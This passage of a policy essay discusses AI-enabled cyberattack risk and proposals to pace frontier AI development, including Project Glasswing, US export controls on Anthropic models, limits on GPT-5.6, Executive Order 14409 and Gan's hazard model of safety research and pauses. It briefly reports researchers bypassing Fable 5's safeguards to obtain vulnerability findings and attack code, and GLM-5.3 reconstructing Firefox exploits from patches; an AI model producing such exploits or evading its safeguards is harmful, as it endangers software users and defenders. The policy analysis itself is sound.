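If all 75 repairs came in the 45 days after the announcement, the other 3,800 or so would take more than six years at the same rate. To finish by early November, seven months after the announcement, maintainers would have had to work about 13 times faster. The comparison is a little harsh, because Anthropic was still early in its usual 90-day period for repairs and probably missed some repairs that maintainers made quietly. But it also reported that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later announced that support would gradually shift from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repairs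 into use.

The length of the head start depends on what counts as its end. AISI reported a similarly large jump in cyber skills in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month, so Anthropic had little lead over its closest rival. The public got a model of this class after 63 days, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse.

The later arrival of comparable open-weight models matters more, because people can remove their safeguards. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release with open weights by the 27th (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared, though it remained well behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws. By mid-October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, close to when Mythos Preview appeared.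 The buffer therefore probably lasted between four months and a little over six, although no single test shows exactly when it ended.

Anthropic acknowledged that the organisations needing stronger defences far outnumbered the partners it had chosen. Defenders without access to a closed model may have to use an open one. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that openness helps to stop further attacks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points seem right, but they apply to different defenders, since Hugging Face employs people who can use a new model immediately and few hospitals do.

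### Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for trusted partners. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export control powers of its kind. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

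Fable 5 was removed because of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, removing Fable 5 did nothing to delay this danger, though officials may reasonably have worried that the same method would unlock other capabilities.

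Fortune (2026) reports that the government let over 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The main repair was a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests, which CyberScoop says will probably make Fable 5 harder to use for defence. The controls also deprived defenders of Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and foreign partners for longer. DW reports that the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees and that the government can reimpose it.

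On 25 June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company in advance to restrict a model's launch. The next day, OpenAI offered the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released it to everyone 13 days later, on 9 July.

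During those 13 days CAISI ran more tests, but neither it nor OpenAI has reported that the approved companies repaired any flaws. Thirteen days would have been too short for many repairs anyway, since Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. OpenAI said it did not want staggered releases to become its normal practice. According to *Scoop* (2026), a White House official told Axios that companies need no permission and decide the timing themselves.

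### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June meant to make such arrangements more regular. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a voluntary scheme and rules out any compulsory licence. A developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

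An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed up to 90 days, but companies objected that this would slow their releases (EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*). The difference matters because the software industry conventionally gives developers 90 days to repair a flaw before anyone publishes the details. Thirty days is enough to test a model and repair the most urgent flaws it finds, but probably not to repair most of them. Trusted partners get early access in addition to the 30 days, and the order sets no length for it.

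Officials finished the detailed framework in August and kept it private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September, so outsiders can't check what anyone has fixed under it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes complaints from companies that do not know which models the rules cover or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that US allies and independent researchers are equally uninformed.

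The framework also leaves out open models, as another *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reports. This omission has some logic, because the most dangerous capabilities have so far appeared first in closed models. But the release of an open-weight model ends the buffer, and nobody can reverse it. An American company could therefore publish the weights of a model that matched the best closed models of a few months earlier without any review under the framework.

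| Attempt | Length | Known repairs | Who had no early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | 63 days until a public release with safeguards | Many flaws in partners' software, but only 75 serious ones in open-source software by 22 May | Most organisations, including most hospitals and small utilities |
| Controls on Anthropic | 19 days for Fable 5 | A filter against one technique | Everyone at first, then foreign users |
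| Limits on GPT-5.6 | 13 days | None reported | All but about 20 companies |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, then an unspecified period for partners | None published | Anyone the government and developer do not choose |

### Repairs that nobody has installed

Protective technologies have to spread too. A software repair protects only the users who install it, and quantum-resistant encryption protects only those who switch to it. Suppose a software maintainer publishes a repair in month three, and an open-weight model able to exploit the flaw arrives in month six. A user who installs the repair within a week is protected almost three months before the model arrives, while a hospital that takes five months is protected two months after.

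A published repair can even make the wait for an update more dangerous. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can sometimes see a repair before users receive it, and work out what the flaw was by comparing the old code with the new. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six releases of Firefox, producing attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each.

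The software industry usually waits about 45 days after releasing a fix before publishing the details of a flaw, to give people time to update. That delay protects them less if a cheap model can reconstruct the details from the fix itself. Developers can keep security fixes private until the update is ready and install updates automatically. Anthropic also recommends precautions that work before a fix arrives, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. These are especially useful to organisations with old equipment that they can't update.

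## How much protection a delay buys

Project Glasswing gave defenders extra time, but repairs to open-source software lagged far behind. A delay lowers risk only if protective work advances while it lasts. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, writes that safe AI development depends on progress on safety, the ability to judge how large the risks are, and restraint. If people have restraint without the other two, a delay can even make a catastrophe more likely.

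### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation. A world with nuclear weapons, for example, runs some risk of nuclear war every year, even if nobody invents anything new. Step risk comes with each advance, such as training an AI model more capable than any before it. Waiting does not reduce step risk unless people use the time to make the step safer.

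Both can be measured as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose that a company's current model carries a hazard of 0.01 a month, and that moving to a stronger model adds 0.5 all at once. Leaving aside whatever happens after the move, the company's choices look like this:

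| What the company does | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves now | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Waits a year, and research halves the step hazard | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% |
| Waits a year, and research achieves nothing | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 46% |
| Waits a year with a current model five times as dangerous, and research halves the step hazard | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 57% |

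In the last row, the research succeeds, but waiting is still a mistake because the current model is too dangerous to keep running for a year.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a general rule for short pauses. Let A be the hazard still to come, m the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the monthly hazard of standing still. If development afterwards resumes exactly as before, a pause lowers risk when

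mA > w.

With A = 0.5 and w = 0.01, research has to remove more than 2% of the remaining hazard each month. With the more dangerous model it has to remove more than 10%.

### Gan's model of frontier AI

Gan, an economist, applies this reasoning to the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. He assumes this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

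In his model, AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The total doubles every six months. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

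Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

A regulator wants to make two promises. The first is that the combined monthly hazard from the three leading companies will never exceed 0.0492, or about 1.6% each. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival take the lead.

If the companies had no safety knowledge, operating the final model alone would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the companies would need about 17 months. They have 30 months, 18 of full-speed development and 12 of permitted delay.

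The two promises are therefore compatible, but only if safety research achieves each halving within about 5.1 months. If each halving took longer, 30 months would be too short under any policy.

The 17 months are also a minimum, because they leave no computing power for building the final model. To solve this, Gan proposes that the companies spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. By then they have four times as much computing power, so work that would have taken half of their computing power a year earlier takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

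| Plan | Safety productivity it needs, compared with Gan's assumption | Loss of five-year service value | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | – | None | 75% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | At least 69% | 13% | 8% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then a mix of safety and customers | At least 100% | 4.1% | 8% |

The 8% in the second row is for the least favourable case, in which safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is as productive as he assumes, the risk falls to 2%.

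Although customers get nothing for 30 months under this plan, the loss is only 13%, because most of the five years' value comes near the end, when computing power has grown and the models are better. But Gan also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the companies do. It is hard to see who would pay for new data centres during 30 months without customers, so the third plan looks more realistic, although it requires more confidence in safety research.

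### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. It put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development continues at full speed, and thought that a regime of risk assessments and caps could lower this to about 40%. The 18 months and the one-year limit on delay are also its judgements. Gan notes that AI researchers give much lower estimates in surveys, with medians of 5 to 10%.

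The productivity of safety research is the most important input, and Gan had to infer it. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, and a 40% chance to 0.51. He assumed that the whole improvement came from a 12-month pause with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power. That requires each month of research to remove about 8.3% of all later hazard, halving it every eight months. In the model, putting all computing power into safety research makes it 2.7 times as fast, which gives the 2.9 months.

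Gan's model assumes that safety research works, so it can't be evidence that it does. It is useful for working out what follows if the research works at a given rate, and which assumptions matter. One of them is that lessons learned on early models carry over to later ones. If half of the knowledge is lost as capability rises, spending the first year on safety no longer keeps both promises, even if research is as productive as Gan assumes.

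### When slowing down raises risk

Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. Rules that set minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because they slow development and leave people exposed to each model for longer. Making researchers use old models raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule slows progress most towards the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

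A ceiling on monthly risk has the same weakness. In the scenario, the hazard first exceeds the ceiling in month 13, so the companies start to slow down only when their models are already dangerous. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, they need to delay by 25 months to stay under the ceiling, and if it is a quarter as productive, they need 52. A modest monthly risk adds up over such a long time, and even 30 months at the ceiling would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed.

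Gan tried ten versions of the safety technology, which differed in, for example, whether research becomes more productive as models improve. The ceiling lowered the chance of catastrophe by 74 percentage points in the best version and raised it by 24 in the worst. Pausing near the start and moving the freed computing power into safety research lowered the risk more dependably, by 21 to 68 points.

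Early pauses do well because the models are still fairly safe and almost all of the danger lies ahead. With research at its usual level, a one-month pause is worthwhile until just before month 16 of 18. Waiting a little may be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge fades. With both effects included, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9, but starting then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

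### Anthropic's delay

The first real attempt by a leading company was much smaller. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described steps that Anthropic, which he runs, was taking on its own. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

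Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and they lose only the extra help the new model would have given them.

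Suppose the next model would make research 6% faster (an invented figure). If it is delayed by 42 days, researchers spend those days on work that would have taken about 39.6 days with the model, so they lose about 2.4 days. If the model would double the speed of research, the same work would have taken 21 days, so they lose three weeks. A pause of this kind would therefore achieve more later on, when each new model speeds up research more.

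The 14-day wait sounds shorter but should achieve more if Anthropic maintains it, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

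These estimates depend heavily on the model. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a research result will be useful in practice. This variant predicts that AI will dominate top experts in February 2029. Using the AI Futures Project's assumption about that rate of improvement, and changing nothing else, moves the date 20 months earlier, to June 2027. That shift is far larger than any effect of Anthropic's measures.

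Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the sales Anthropic would lose, even if the delay hardly postpones the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing to do is stop.

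The delay could still do more good than two or three days suggests, because the protective lead also depends on how soon the protection is ready. If the extra attention to security lets Anthropic protect its weights a month sooner, the lead grows by more than a month, nearly all of it from the faster security work. But outsiders can't yet tell what Anthropic did with the time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. In that case, training would be no further behind than it would have been without the delay. Another commenter replies that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, one of its employees would probably say so.

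### Proposals for coordinated pacing

When one company holds back and its competitors do not, the technology arrives later by at most that company's lead. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Amodei among the signatories.

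*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper from the University of Chicago, offers an explanation for why people would ask for limits on their own work. In its model, once the market is large enough, companies race to build AI that matches people at most tasks, even though each expects to end up worse off as a result. A company in that position would welcome a rule that binds its competitors too.

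The most ambitious plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence. Axios reports that it would do this by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

More immediate proposals differ mainly in what they would limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests basing the limit on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This is close to a pure case of differential technology development, because developers could not take the next dangerous step until they had taken a specific protective one.

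But pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

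Developers could also keep discovering better training methods without using them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, progress could jump most of the way back to its original path. Spies might also steal the unused methods. The three researchers still support the proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and because governments could lift the limit gradually.

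In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting computing power instead. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI systems doing AI research drive very rapid progress. They think a year is probably too little to prevent disaster and should be used to set up something more lasting.

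The AI Futures Project's own estimates show how much the mechanism matters:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every frontier model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
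| A 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year | The intelligence explosion |

Amodei would like a law requiring the 60- to 90-day wait. As Gould and Bostock point out, he hoped in his earlier essay that pacing would buy "an extra year or two", but by these estimates the wait would buy much less.

Another approach is to let companies proceed only when they can make a convincing case that a new model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while under pressure to approve. He also thinks companies would slow down too late. Gan's results support this second point, since the ceiling Gan models fails when it takes effect only after AI models have become dangerous. Koh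 and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits avoid this problem by restricting scale from the start.

### Whether rivals would catch up

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. China's open-weight models have trailed by even less on some measures. If safety requires a delay longer than the lead, the United States can't delay that long and stay ahead.

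Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways of holding China back.

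These replies work for delays of up to about a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up some of the lead, and the negotiations might fail. But if he is right about how long safety will take, a slowdown by the United States alone would not be enough either.

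### How anyone would enforce it

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it, so its supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down now, with little setup.

The detailed proposals have begun to answer Leicht. Larsen and Dean want companies to log and classify every job that runs on their chips and publish the totals, and they want an independent auditor to check the figures. For waiting periods, annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that the wait start on the day a company sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from a model's exact weights. Changing the weights changes the code, so the company could not test one model and then use another.

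Neither proposal deals fully with work that has mixed effects. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that many cases are borderline. Auditors would have to judge what researchers are using chips for, which is much harder than counting the chips. A strict auditor could discourage some useful safety work, while a lenient one would let companies relabel their capability research as safety work.

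### What people would lose

Delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths. He still concludes that companies must slow down, because risk prevention needs time to keep up.

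wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears a permanent loss. The essay argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause might mean that nobody ever develops superintelligence. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this very unlikely. If AI is so valuable, she argues, people are not going to forget about it. The essay itself says that chips would keep improving after the investment dried up, which suggests a long delay more than a permanent one.

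We can work out how likely a permanent halt would have to be for the objection to succeed. Suppose, generously to wolajacy, that never developing superintelligence would be as bad as the catastrophe. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a pause, p′ the chance if development resumes after one, and q the chance that it never resumes. Leaving aside the cost of the delay itself, the pause is worthwhile if

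q < (p − p′)/(1 − p′).

With Gan's figures of 75% and 8%, the pause is worthwhile unless the chance of a permanent halt is above 73%. If the pause would lower the risk only from 5% to 1%, a 4% chance of a permanent halt is enough to make it a mistake. People who disagree about pausing may therefore agree about how easily investment would recover, and disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is and how much safety researchers would achieve during the pause.
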